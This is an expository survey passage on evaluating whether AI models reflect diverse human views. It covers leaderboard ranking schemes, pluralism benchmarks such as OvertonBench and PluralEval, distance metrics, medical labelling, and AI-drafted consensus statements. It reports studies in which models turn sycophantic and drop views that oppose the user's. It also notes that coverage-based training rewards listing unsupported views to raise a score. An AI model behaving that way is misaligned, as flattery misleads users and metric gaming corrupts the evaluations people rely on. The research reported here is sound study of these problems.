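Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank, in which each developer must rank its own models. If the votes put some of those models in a different order, the models in dispute all get the lowest score among them. For example, a developer might enter an original and a copy, and rank the original first. The original keeps its own score even if the copy scores higher by luck, because the copy's score is then lowered to match. The developer's best score is therefore the one it would have had without the copy, except that the copy's presence slightly affects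 the other scores.

This removes the advantage of luck, but when tastes differ, releasing a near-copy of a model can raise the original's rank even with unlimited votes. In an example from an earlier section, most people preferred model A to both B and C, but Bradley-Terry put B first because C was on the leaderboard. If C is an inferior version of B, B's developer moved B into first place by releasing C.

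A maximal lottery would give A all the probability with or without C. More generally, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* proves that adding versions of a model that do no better than the original against any rival leaves every other model's probability unchanged, and that this also holds for robust lotteries. The theorem takes the margins as given, but with ten votes per pair, a copy can easily do better than the original against some rival by luck, and then the theorem no longer applies.

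Local stability can require a list to include near-copies of a model. Suppose 60 percent of users like one developer's model best, and the developer adds a version so similar that half of those users prefer it. If a list of four leaves the new version out, 30 percent of users prefer an excluded model to everything on the list, which is over the limit of 25 percent. So the list must include the new version, which takes a place that could have gone to a different kind of model. In one run of the Arena simulation, a stable ranking had three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first six places.

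Greedy selection of models handles copies better, because a second version of a model covers few votes that the original missed. When Moondra and colleagues added models in order of global rank, including the March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro alongside Gemini 2.5 Pro raised coverage only from 10.6 to 11.3 percent. The underlying rankings still come from Bradley-Terry, so copies can affect them.

### What each method offers

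| | Locally stable list | Robust lottery | Portfolio of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Any group larger than 1/k whose members share a favourite, even if nobody has identified the group | The worst-served of the groups that the evaluator has named | Nobody in particular, since it counts votes and not people |
| Data it needs | Several comparisons from each person | Each voter's group, and enough votes on every pair in every group | Votes labeled by language and task |
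| Effect of near-copies | Can force them onto the list | Small if there are enough votes | Can distort each ranking |
| What a reader does with it | Tries the top k models and keeps one | Draws a model at random, or treats the likely ones as a shortlist | Uses the ranking for their own language or task |

A stable list is the most natural of the three for an individual choosing a chatbot, if they are willing to try several models. A lottery suits a company that divides requests among models, and the company can add a limit on average cost or delay to the calculation. Getting a different model every day would be odd for an individual, so the shortlist is more useful to them than the probabilities. A portfolio helps someone who already knows which ranking applies to them, but a reliable ranking for their language or task would help them just as much.

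All three methods choose among existing models without changing their answers. Using several models adds some variety, but the study of 13 languages described earlier suggests that it adds less than different people would.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea inside a single model, which is trained so that its answer probabilities form a maximal lottery over possible answers. The model varies its answers when people's preferences form a cycle. When two thirds of people prefer one answer and one third prefer another, it gives the majority's answer every time, unlike a maximally inclusive model.

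## Testing whether answers cover the range of human views

The methods in the previous section use votes to choose among models. An evaluator can also check whether a single model's answers reflect the range of views people hold. This requires a record of those views and a decision about what the model should do when people disagree.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralism to aim for. A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, which the inclusive objective was meant to reward. It has Overton pluralism, named after the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time (the Overton window), if it presents every reasonable answer. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive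 but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population agree with it. A model has steerable pluralism if it can faithfully adopt a perspective that the user requests.

A model can achieve any one of these and fail at the other two. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50 percent of residents want a broad expansion, 30 percent want an expansion with exemptions, and 20 percent want no change.

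| How the model answers | Distributional | Overton | Steerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives one opinion at random, in 50–30–20 proportions, whatever the user asks for | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Always sets out all three opinions, even when asked to argue for one | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Argues for a broad expansion unless the user requests another view | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Before running any of these tests, an evaluator must choose which population to match, which answers count as reasonable, or which perspectives a user may request. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn Overton window can create false balance, and that a distributional model will repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it.

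### Measuring how far apart two splits are

Survey questions with fixed options are the easiest to score. Let P be the shares of people who choose each option and Q the model's shares. The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

It runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the model's answers that would have to change for the two splits to match.

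The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each split with M, the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL is the divergence in the theorems about the inclusive objective. Researchers often report the square root of JS, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, which also ranges from 0 to 1 when the logarithms are base 2.

Either distance can be small when a minority view has vanished. Suppose people split 90, 7 and 3 percent over three options.

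| Model's split | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon distance | KL(P‖Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87, 10, 3 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| 93, 7, 0 | 0.03 | 0.12 | Infinite |

Total variation gives the two models the same score, although the second never gives the answer that 3 percent of people would choose. The Jensen-Shannon distance separates them, but 0.12 would still look excellent. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ways of predicting national survey results with four small open models and found average distances from 0.24 to 0.48. KL(P‖Q) detects the missing view, but it is infinite whether 3 percent or 30 percent of people hold that view. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend reporting a distance and a separate check for missing answers.

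Testing whether a model ever expresses a rare view takes many samples. If 3 percent of people hold a view and a model gives it exactly that often, the view will still be missing from 22 percent of tests with 50 samples and 5 percent of tests with 100.

Neither distance accounts for the order of the options. If everyone chooses "strongly agree", a model that always answers "agree" has a total variation distance of 1, the same as one that always answers "strongly disagree". The Wasserstein distance accounts for order by measuring both how many answers would have to move to match people's answers and how far along the scale they would have to move.

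Errors can also cancel out between groups. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, one group chooses option A 80 percent of the time and another group of equal size chooses it 20 percent of the time, but a model predicts 20 percent for the first and 80 percent for the second. The total variation distance between the predicted and actual answers is 0 for the whole population and 0.6 for each group.

### Stating a split and reproducing it

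In the tests by Jang and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4o was better at stating how a population's views are split than at reproducing that split through repeated answers. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found that the training that turns a model into an assistant usually makes it better at the first task and much worse at the second.

One study compared three pretrained models with assistants built from them. It used 59 economics questions from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey and tested whether the models could reproduce how answers were split in the whole sample and in six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants. Each model gave interview answers in its own words, and an AI judge matched each answer to a survey option. The table gives the average total variation distance between the models' answers and the real survey results.

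| Model | Stating: base | Stating: assistant | Reproducing: base | Reproducing: assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |

The assistants' sampled answers were further from public opinion than an uninformed guess that gives every option an equal share, which would score 0.271. The base models did about as well as that guess on total variation and clearly better on the Wasserstein distance. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest error, 0.142, but was tested only on stating each option's share. Developers do not release base versions of the strongest models, so outsiders cannot check whether the same tradeoff holds for them.

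The assistants also exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their real size, while the base models shrank them to about 70 percent. Exaggeration matters for steerable pluralism because a model can move in the right direction and still end up further from the group it is meant to represent. Suppose a group splits 60–40 and the model's default is 50–50. If naming the group moves the model to 90–10, its total variation distance from the group rises from 0.1 to 0.3. Wu and Bodhwani suggest subtracting the distance after steering from the distance before it. The result here is −0.2, which is negative because steering failed to bring the model closer to the group.

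In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on a wider set of tasks, including economic games and personality questionnaires. They scored the models on predictions about individuals and on the spread of answers across a population. General-purpose models predicted the population's average more accurately than models trained specifically on behavioural data, but underestimated how much people differ.

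Scores for predicting individuals' choices can conflict with scores for matching the spread of choices across a population. Predicting the majority's choice for everyone is right about the most individuals, for the same reason that a fixed answer wins votes, but it gets the spread wrong. Better information about each person eases the conflict, and Huang and colleagues improved both scores by training models on varied behavioural data.

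### Three tests for open-ended answers

Most requests to a chatbot don't come with a list of possible answers, so evaluators have to compare free text with what people wrote or believe. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced OvertonBench, which tests whether people find their views in a model's answer. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) introduced PluralEval, which checks answers against opinions from online discussions. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) measured how much of the range of human writing a model's answers cover.

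| | Source of the reference views | What decides whether an answer matches | Measure of answers that match nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| OvertonBench | 1,208 people in the United States | Ratings by people who hold the view | None |
| PluralEval | Reddit comments | An AI judge | Precision, the share of a model's opinions that match a human one |
| Yang and colleagues | Earlier human answers to the same task | Distance between texts, computed by a language model | Share of answers close to a human one |

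### Do people find their own view in the answer?

OvertonBench has 60 questions on politics, religion, family and other subjects where people's values differ. Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited a sample that matched the US census on age, gender and ethnicity and was balanced by political party. Each participant answered three questions in a few sentences. For each question, participants also rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented their perspective, and voted on whether they agreed with other participants' statements. An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model counted as covering a viewpoint if that group gave its answer an average rating of at least 4.

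The eight models covered between 35 and 41 percent of viewpoints. A second score weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. For a question about gun control, the algorithm found six viewpoints, one of them held by 61 percent of participants. An answer that covered only that viewpoint and one held by 5 percent would score 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted.

The models averaged 0.48 on the weighted score. A model that covered only the largest viewpoint on every question would score 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher than that. The models therefore often failed to cover the views of the largest group as well as those of smaller groups.

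Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised the unweighted score to 0.69. Different models may well serve different people, but chance probably accounts for some of the increase. About 60 people answered each question, so the five smaller viewpoints on gun control would have had about five people each. Suppose the people who hold a view would rate an answer 3.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2. A group of five would average 4 or more about one time in five, while a group of 37 would do so less than one time in a hundred. Pooling the models gives each small group eight chances to reach 4 by luck.

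Models that covered more viewpoints on the 15 political questions tended to be seen as more slanted in an earlier study of perceived political bias. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that neutrality and pluralism may conflict, since a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most views. But the correlation of −0.41 is based on only seven models. With so few, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least that strong more than a third of the time.

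The paper also proposes Gemini 2.5 Pro as a cheaper substitute for human raters. Gemini predicted a participant's rating of one answer from their written view and their ratings of the other seven. Its average error was 0.66 points, compared with 0.70 for averaging the seven known ratings.

The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and AI scores, but each ranking behind that figure used Gemini's ratings for one model and human ratings for the other seven. If all eight models are ranked once by their published Gemini scores and once by their human scores, the correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked seventh on human scores and first on Gemini's. The human scores were close together, so small errors could reorder them, but the AI judge is still much less reliable for ranking models than 0.88 suggests.

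### Opinions from online discussions

Mundada and colleagues took their reference views from about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal disputes. Their software splits the comments into individual claims, groups claims that mean the same thing, and uses an AI judge to identify which groups a model's answer covers.

When the prompt revealed what the user believed, models covered fewer views and tended to leave out those that opposed the user's. This is a form of sycophancy, which means telling users what they seem to want to hear. It also affected judgments about other people. GPT-4.1 picked the more popular of two opinions 77 percent of the time after a neutral prompt, but 71 percent after one that included a belief. Telling a model about themselves can therefore narrow the answer users get even when they want a full range of views, which complicates the suggestion that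 they can get variety by saying more about what they want.

The AI judge agreed with human raters on 80 of 100 test pairs. In most of its errors, it was too lenient, counting an opinion on the same topic as a match when the substance differed. Mundada and colleagues argue in their replies to the paper's reviewers that this does not affect comparisons between models, because the judge is equally lenient with all of them. But longer answers could benefit more, since mentioning more topics gives the judge more chances to find a match. One reviewer also objected that the sycophancy test combined the views from several of a model's answers, although a user normally reads only one.

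Evaluators could first test a judge's skills with *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark on which models count opinions, match equivalent ones and identify which side a text takes. It also draws on Reddit, and the paper warns that some of the comments are only loosely related to the opinions they are meant to illustrate.

Splitting comments into claims loses information about which claims go together. One person may oppose a tax because it is unfair and another because it would not work, and an answer that lists both points may not resemble either person's reasoning. To address this, *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares human and AI-written book reviews in two ways. It measures how many individual points the models cover, then groups whole reviews by their combinations of points and measures how many of those groups the models cover.

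### Models cluster near the centre of human writing

Yang and colleagues measured coverage without defining any views in advance. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A human answer counts as covered if at least one of the model's answers falls within a set distance of it. To see how well people's answers cover one another, they repeated the calculation with an equal number of other human answers in place of the model's.

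The tasks were to think of unusual uses for an object, name words with unrelated meanings, and write Harry Potter fan fiction. The model figures are averages over five open models at two randomness settings.

| Task | Human answers covered by models | Covered by other people | Model answers close to a human one | Other people's answers close to a human one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 35% | 89% | 94% | 90% |
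| Unrelated words | 39% | 89% | 98% | 93% |
| Fan fiction | 47% | 89% | 97% | 90% |

The models gave answers outside the human range less often than people did. They covered the most typical human answers fairly well but trailed people most on unusual ones. More random sampling raised coverage of unusual uses from 21 to 50 percent, while the share of answers close to a human one fell from 97 to 92 percent.

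Combining models helped less than it did in OvertonBench. Each added model covered few human answers that the others had missed, and the whole pool still covered less than a single group of people did, even though it contained more answers than the group did. Unlike the pooled OvertonBench score, this result does not depend on the average ratings of a few people.

The size of the gap depends on how close two texts must be to count as a match. Across the three distances in the main comparison, the models' coverage for unusual uses ranged from 21 to 60 percent of people's coverage. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so these figures may not apply to the strongest current models.

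Some of what the models missed may not matter much. In fan fiction, the missed passages more often had fragmentary prose or characters from outside the Harry Potter books. Those passages could be inventive or just badly written, and coverage gives both equal weight.

### Similar answers, and scores that struggle with disagreement

*Artificial Hivemind*, the study of repeated answers described earlier, also reports the similarity of models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, on a scale where 1 means identical. When one model answered the same prompt repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Even with a sampling method designed to increase variety, 61 percent of pairs of answers from the same model had a similarity above 0.8.

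Random pairs of answers to different prompts scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but they are a poor benchmark because two people answering the same question would also give related answers. Yang and colleagues compared models with groups of people, which is better evidence that models give a narrower range of answers than people do, at least on the three tasks they used.

The paper also tested whether automatic scores agree with people when tastes differ, using 31,250 human judgments with 25 annotators per example. Reward models and AI judges followed human ratings less closely on answers that divided the annotators, even when those answers were of similar overall quality. Some of this decline is expected, because answers with nearly the same average rating leave little to predict, and people agree with one another less on disputed items. Even so, developers who use these scores to choose between answers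 will get the least reliable guidance where people's tastes differ most.

### Scoring well by listing everything

A model could raise its coverage by adding opinions that nobody holds or wants to read about, in the hope that some of them match. Wu and Bodhwani propose reporting two figures:

Coverage = (human views in the answer) / (all human views)

Validity = (human views in the answer) / (all views in the answer)

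If people hold six views and an answer lists those six along with 14 others, its coverage is 100 percent and its validity is 30 percent. OvertonBench reports only coverage, although its participants might give a low rating to an answer that spends half a line on their view. An AI judge that only checks whether a view appears would count that half line as full coverage.

The risk grows when developers train models on coverage. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rewarded small models for matching more of the reference views and for keeping the listed views distinct from one another. Neither part of the reward falls when a model adds a distinct view that matches nothing, so guessing can only help. After this training, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47 on an automatic test of coverage, while the untrained version scored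 27 when prompted for several perspectives. AI generated the reference views and people then reviewed them, so some of the improvement may come from learning another model's account of what people disagree about.

A penalty for unsupported views would discourage guessing, but if it were too strong, models might go back to giving a single answer. They already do this too often on some factual questions. *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* tested four models on 1,139 disputed claims from the public database Wikidata. None of the models reliably acknowledged the dispute, and letting them reason before answering hurt more than it helped.

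## When one answer should serve everyone, and who decides

Most of the scores described so far are higher when a model reflects more of what people think or like. Whether a model should depends on why people's answers differ. Some people may be mistaken, the answer may be unknown, tastes may vary, or values may conflict.

In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) divide disagreement between annotators into noise, which hides the true label, and signal, which reflects people's own beliefs and experiences. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so disagreement is noise. Judging whether a remark is sexist draws on personal beliefs, so an evaluator should record the disagreement. Image classification falls in between, because a photo can be ambiguous even when the instructions are clear.

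Evaluators can do damage by treating meaningful disagreement between raters as noise. Kraus and Kroll describe how UCLA researchers who wanted high agreement devised a scheme for rating television violence that put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

The division into noise and signal does not separate taste from conflicts of values, although they call for different scores.

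| Prompt | Why people's answers vary | What a good score rewards |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Error | The correct answer, however few people choose it |
| What illness explains these symptoms? | Uncertainty | Probabilities that match how often such patients have each illness |
| What should I call my grey cat? | Taste | Names this user likes, or variety if the model knows nothing about the user |
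| Should the law allow assisted dying? | Conflict of values | Correct facts and a fair account of each serious position |
| How can I secretly track my partner's phone? | Conflict of values, and uncertainty about what the user intends | Protecting the partner without refusing harmless requests |

Disagreement over a single prompt can also have several causes. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that different groups can read ambiguous wording differently, so an apparent clash of values may begin with an unclear question.

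### A popular mistake

Suppose 60 percent of annotators think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the rest know that it is Canberra. A model that always answers "Sydney" wins most of the votes. The inclusive objective also scores a model that says "Sydney" 60 percent of the time above one that says "Canberra" 99 percent of the time, with an average log-probability of −0.67 per vote against −2.77. Merging labels makes this worse because it hides the minority who know the answer.

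Kraus and Kroll recommend clear instructions, practice rounds and short tasks to reduce noise. These steps prevent careless mistakes but don't correct a false belief that many people share. Correcting that requires an answer key or annotators who check a source before they vote.

### Why opinions don't give medical probabilities

Arumugam and colleagues suggest medical diagnosis as another use for inclusive models. If a patient has symptoms unlike any in the training data, a model that spreads its probability over several diagnoses would show the physician how uncertain its diagnosis is.

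They acknowledge that the diagnosis example involves a different kind of uncertainty. Their amateur writer benefits from variety because people's tastes differ, and those tastes would still differ if the model knew them perfectly. The model's uncertainty about a diagnosis comes from its own ignorance, which more data could reduce. But a maximally inclusive model, by definition, matches the share of people who favour each answer, which can be far from the chance that a patient has each illness.

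Suppose that of every 100 patients with a certain kind of headache, 90 have a migraine and 10 have bleeding in the brain. Every competent doctor asked for the most likely diagnosis will say migraine. A model that matches the doctors' answers therefore gives bleeding a probability of zero, even though a 10 percent chance would justify an urgent scan. Theorem 4 doesn't help, because its guarantee to planners covers people's favourite answers, not patients' illnesses.

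Expert votes can also be a poor guide to the reference diagnosis. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) asked six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, to diagnose 190 skin images that a set of AI models had all misclassified and 80 that the models had all classified correctly. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

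| | Images the models got right | Images the models got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' agreement with the dataset's labels | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Dermatologists' agreement with one another | 0.46 | 0.28 |

On the difficult images, the dermatologists still agreed with one another somewhat, but they matched the labels hardly better than chance. Some of those labels may be wrong, because selecting images on which every model contradicts the label tends to turn up labelling mistakes. Other images were blurred. The study therefore can't show how often the dermatologists were wrong, but it gives a reason not to read their vote shares as probabilities.

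Disagreement among doctors is not a reliable sign that the medicine is uncertain. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met set criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. Compared with cases that had no uncertainty, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the question was ambiguously phrased or lacked information, but no higher when the medical facts themselves were uncertain. The physicians were grading answers rather than making diagnoses, and most cases had only two graders. Even so, an evaluator who used their disagreement to measure medical uncertainty would mostly have measured other things.

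*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) warns that keeping only the majority's diagnosis favours models that match that label over models that predict realistic uncertainty. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) recommends soft labels, which give each possible diagnosis a probability based on the annotators' judgments. Soft labels preserve disagreement, but they still record opinions rather than confirmed diagnoses.

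An evaluator can reward accurate probabilities by scoring the model on ln P(confirmed diagnosis), but this requires biopsies or later tests to confirm what patients had. In the headache example, a model that states 90 and 10 percent averages −0.33, and one that rules out bleeding scores minus infinity. Even biopsies are imperfect, since specialists who examine the same skin sample agree only moderately. The model must also report its probabilities, because a physician who sees only one sampled diagnosis can't tell how uncertain the model is.

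### Taste and moral disagreement

Votes are the right evidence for choosing a cat's name, because people can't be wrong about which name they like. They can press the wrong button, but *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an estimate that pure annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets. The case for inclusive evaluation is strongest for requests like this, since no answer is correct for everyone and a user who dislikes one name can ask for another.

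People can also disagree about a moral question such as assisted dying without having made a mistake. Overton pluralism, in which one answer presents the range of reasonable views, suits such a question better than drawing an opinion at random in proportion to the polls. A random draw would show each user one side's view, with no sign that the other existed. Some parts of the question are factual, such as what safeguards existing laws include, and evaluators still need an answer key for those.

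*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that pluralism depends on how a model behaves during a conversation, as well as on a well-chosen spread of answers. If half the public supports assisted dying and a model tells every user that they are right, its answers match public opinion overall, but no user hears a reason to reconsider. An evaluator could test for this by posing as users with opposite views, pushing back on the model's replies, and checking whether it changes its position only when given a reason.

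### When the person at risk has no vote

Someone who asks how to track a partner's phone secretly will probably prefer an answer that works. On Arena, the person who writes the prompt also votes on the answers, and the partner who would be harmed has no say.

Surveying the whole population would include people who side with the partner, but matching their views would still be unsafe. If 1 percent of people prefer full instructions, a maximally inclusive model would give them 1 percent of the time, and someone who asked 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting them at least once. A better score would penalise dangerous help according to the harm it could do, however many people prefer it. It would also penalise refusing harmless requests, such as a request for help finding a tracker on one's own phone.

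Annotators don't agree on where that line falls. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), AI models labeled examples from a safety dataset, and any two of them gave conflicting labels on 10 to 20 percent of the examples. According to the paper, people would probably disagree more. Some of the disagreement may come from uncertainty about what a user intends, and some from differences in how much risk people will accept, but a service still has to adopt one rule.

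Kraus and Kroll describe how one technology company chose such a rule when comparing two filters that block unsuitable questions before they reach a workplace chatbot. Of 7,795 questions, many of them controversial, one filter blocked 87 and the other 1,052. Kraus and Kroll took 50 questions that only the stricter filter had blocked and asked 80 people whether each called for a subjective or value-based response. Most ratings leaned towards yes, so the researchers recommended the stricter filter.

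That conclusion goes further than the survey supports. Kraus and Kroll did not ask participants whether the chatbot should refuse these questions, and a question can call for a value judgment without being unsafe. Participants also agreed with each other only slightly (0.21, where 0 is chance), but the researchers averaged the ratings for each question, which discards the disagreement they recommend keeping. They recruited people who resembled the chatbot's users, all fluent English speakers with a degree. This is sensible for a workplace tool, but it would leave out the partner in the tracking example.

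### When a group needs one text

A council that consults residents about a speed limit must publish one policy, so giving each resident a different draft would defeat the purpose. Governments already use AI in such consultations. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) describes 50 cases from 22 countries, and one of the most common uses is to analyse and summarise large numbers of comments.

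*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of whether a language model could write a statement that a divided group would accept. The researchers recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom, in 746 small groups, to write their opinions on political questions. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, then drafted 16 statements for each group. A reward model used each person's written opinion to predict how much they would agree with each draft, and the system chose the draft with the highest average predicted agreement.

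Participants rated the AI's statements alongside the other members' opinions, and they rated their favourite statement above their favourite opinion 65 percent of the time. This comparison favours the AI, because the other members had written their own views without attempting a compromise. In groups that began divided, at least one of the AI's statements won everyone's agreement in 41 percent of rounds.

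The researchers also left some people's opinions out without saying so. Those people agreed with the resulting statements less than the included members did, by an average of 0.47 points on a seven-point scale. A consensus statement therefore depends on whose opinions the organiser includes, even when it is worded as if it represents everyone.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, using a later version called the Habermas Machine. In each of 75 groups of six, one member acted as mediator and wrote a statement for the others. The mediators were trained and promised a bonus, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. Outside judges saw no clear difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the group's opinions or whether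 they included the minority's view.

In the main experiments, participants criticised the first statement and the machine revised it. They preferred the revision in 64 to 68 percent of cases. The share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 percent in one set of experiments, while people who only read and rated one another's opinions did not move closer to agreement.

Tessler and colleagues also estimated from the wording how much weight each statement gave the minority. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and the first statements gave them a weight of 0.29, which rose to 0.36 after the criticism. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes this as over-weighting the minority, but a statement meant for everyone to endorse may need to give more weight to the people who object. The estimates are rough, since the same method explained only 41 percent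 of the variation in participants' stated positions.

A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, gave similar results. The assembly heard no expert testimony, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a group that believed Sydney was the capital of Australia could have agreed on a statement containing that error.

Fair treatment of minorities in groups of five may not carry over to large consultations. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions and had 18 models summarise them. The summaries systematically under-represented minority views. A government that uses a chatbot to summarise thousands of comments risks the same result. The study doesn't show that the Habermas Machine would fail in the same way, because its summaries involved no simulated vote and participants had no chance to object.

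Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that a model that drafts the candidate statements controls the agenda, because even a fair vote can only choose among its drafts. Their alternative represents each participant with a language model and searches, token by token, for the statement that leaves the least satisfied participant as satisfied as possible. It did better than the Habermas Machine by that measure, but it requires the organiser to trust the models that represent the participants.

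Helping a minority during the discussion can backfire too. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 96 people in which AI-generated counterarguments made discussions more balanced and participants more satisfied. When the AI instead passed on the dissenters' own messages, the dissenters took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied.

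### Who gains from inclusion

Arumugam and colleagues use "inclusive" to describe a model's answer probabilities. A developer could make a model inclusive in this sense with survey data and text from the web, without consulting the people whose views the model reflects or giving them anything in return.

In *Provocation*, Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024) question whether even direct consultation benefits the people consulted. They imagine Thuy, a cultural activist in Vietnam, whom a technology company pays once to label photographs of Vietnamese artifacts. Her labels help improve the company's image generator, and the company puts the new version behind a paywall. Thuy's community must then pay for a model its own members helped improve, if their internet connections are good enough to use it. Textbook publishers that once hired Vietnamese advisers may generate pictures instead, and more accurate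 images also make impersonation easier.

The case is invented, though it draws on the researchers' experience of such projects. It shows how inclusion could fail people, but not how often it does. Dalal and colleagues still want marginalised communities to take part in evaluation, and they ask developers to be open about who will benefit and what those benefits depend on.

Leaving people out also causes harm. Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2024), in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Should Not Be This Way*, cite a 2018 report in which 75 percent of workers on a major annotation platform were in the United States and 16 percent in India. They give an invented example of a Canadian school whose AI teaching tool misunderstands students who write in the local French dialect. The same kind of problem occurs in medicine. Cino and colleagues cite research showing that skin-disease models do worse on people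 whose skin colours are rare in the training data. An evaluation without such patients would not reveal the failure, and a hospital might then use the model on them.

These arguments are compatible. Testing a model on Thuy's community can reveal faults that would harm its members, and the company can still owe them more than a single payment, such as free access or a say in how others use their data.

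### Three ways to weight people

Once an evaluator includes several groups, someone must decide how much each one counts. Suppose three groups make up 70, 20 and 10 percent of users and rate their satisfaction with three models from 0 to 100.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (70%) | 90 | 70 | 60 |
| Group B (20%) | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| Group C (10%) | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Average by headcount | **74** | 69.5 | 60 |
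| Average with groups equal | 53.3 | **65** | 60 |
| Score of the worst-off group | 30 | 45 | **60** |

Each rule picks a different model from the same ratings.

Deciding by headcount treats every person alike, but it lets a large group's comfort outweigh a small group's serious loss. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) observes that people often call alignment with average preferences "democratic", even though it smooths over legitimate differences.

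Counting groups equally protects small groups by giving each member of C seven times the weight of a member of A. The result also depends on how the evaluator divides people into groups. If the evaluator splits A into three age bands, each with the same ratings as A, X beats Y by 68 to 67.

Judging by the worst-off group, as a fully robust lottery does, makes the lowest group score as high as possible. Choosing Z over X raises C's score by 30 points and B's by 20, but lowers A's by 30, and A has more than twice as many members as B and C combined. Whether A's loss is fair depends on what the points represent. It might be fair if C's low score means dangerous medical advice, but excessive if it means dull jokes.

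Bakker and colleagues used a formula that covers a range of positions between the average and the worst-off person:

W = [average of u^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here, u is each person's satisfaction, and α sets how much the evaluator dislikes inequality. The formula gives the ordinary average at α = 0 and the geometric mean at α = 1, and it approaches the lowest score as α grows. If each person has their group's score, X wins at α = 0, Y narrowly wins at α = 1, and Z wins at α = 10. Bakker and colleagues note that six reasonable conditions narrow the possible rules to this family, but the conditions don't determine α.

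The formula also assumes that satisfaction can be compared between people. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* calls this assumption questionable and warns that people could gain influence by exaggerating how they feel. The Habermas Machine avoids the problem by combining people's rankings, but rankings don't show how much a bad answer hurts someone.

The choice of rule sometimes makes little difference. When Bakker and colleagues selected statements by the average, by the worst-off member and by a rule in between, they found no reliable difference in people's ratings, perhaps because the drafts that pleased most people also took account of the minority. When the options differ as much as X, Y and Z do, publishing the group scores with the total lets readers see who loses under the chosen rule and apply a different one.
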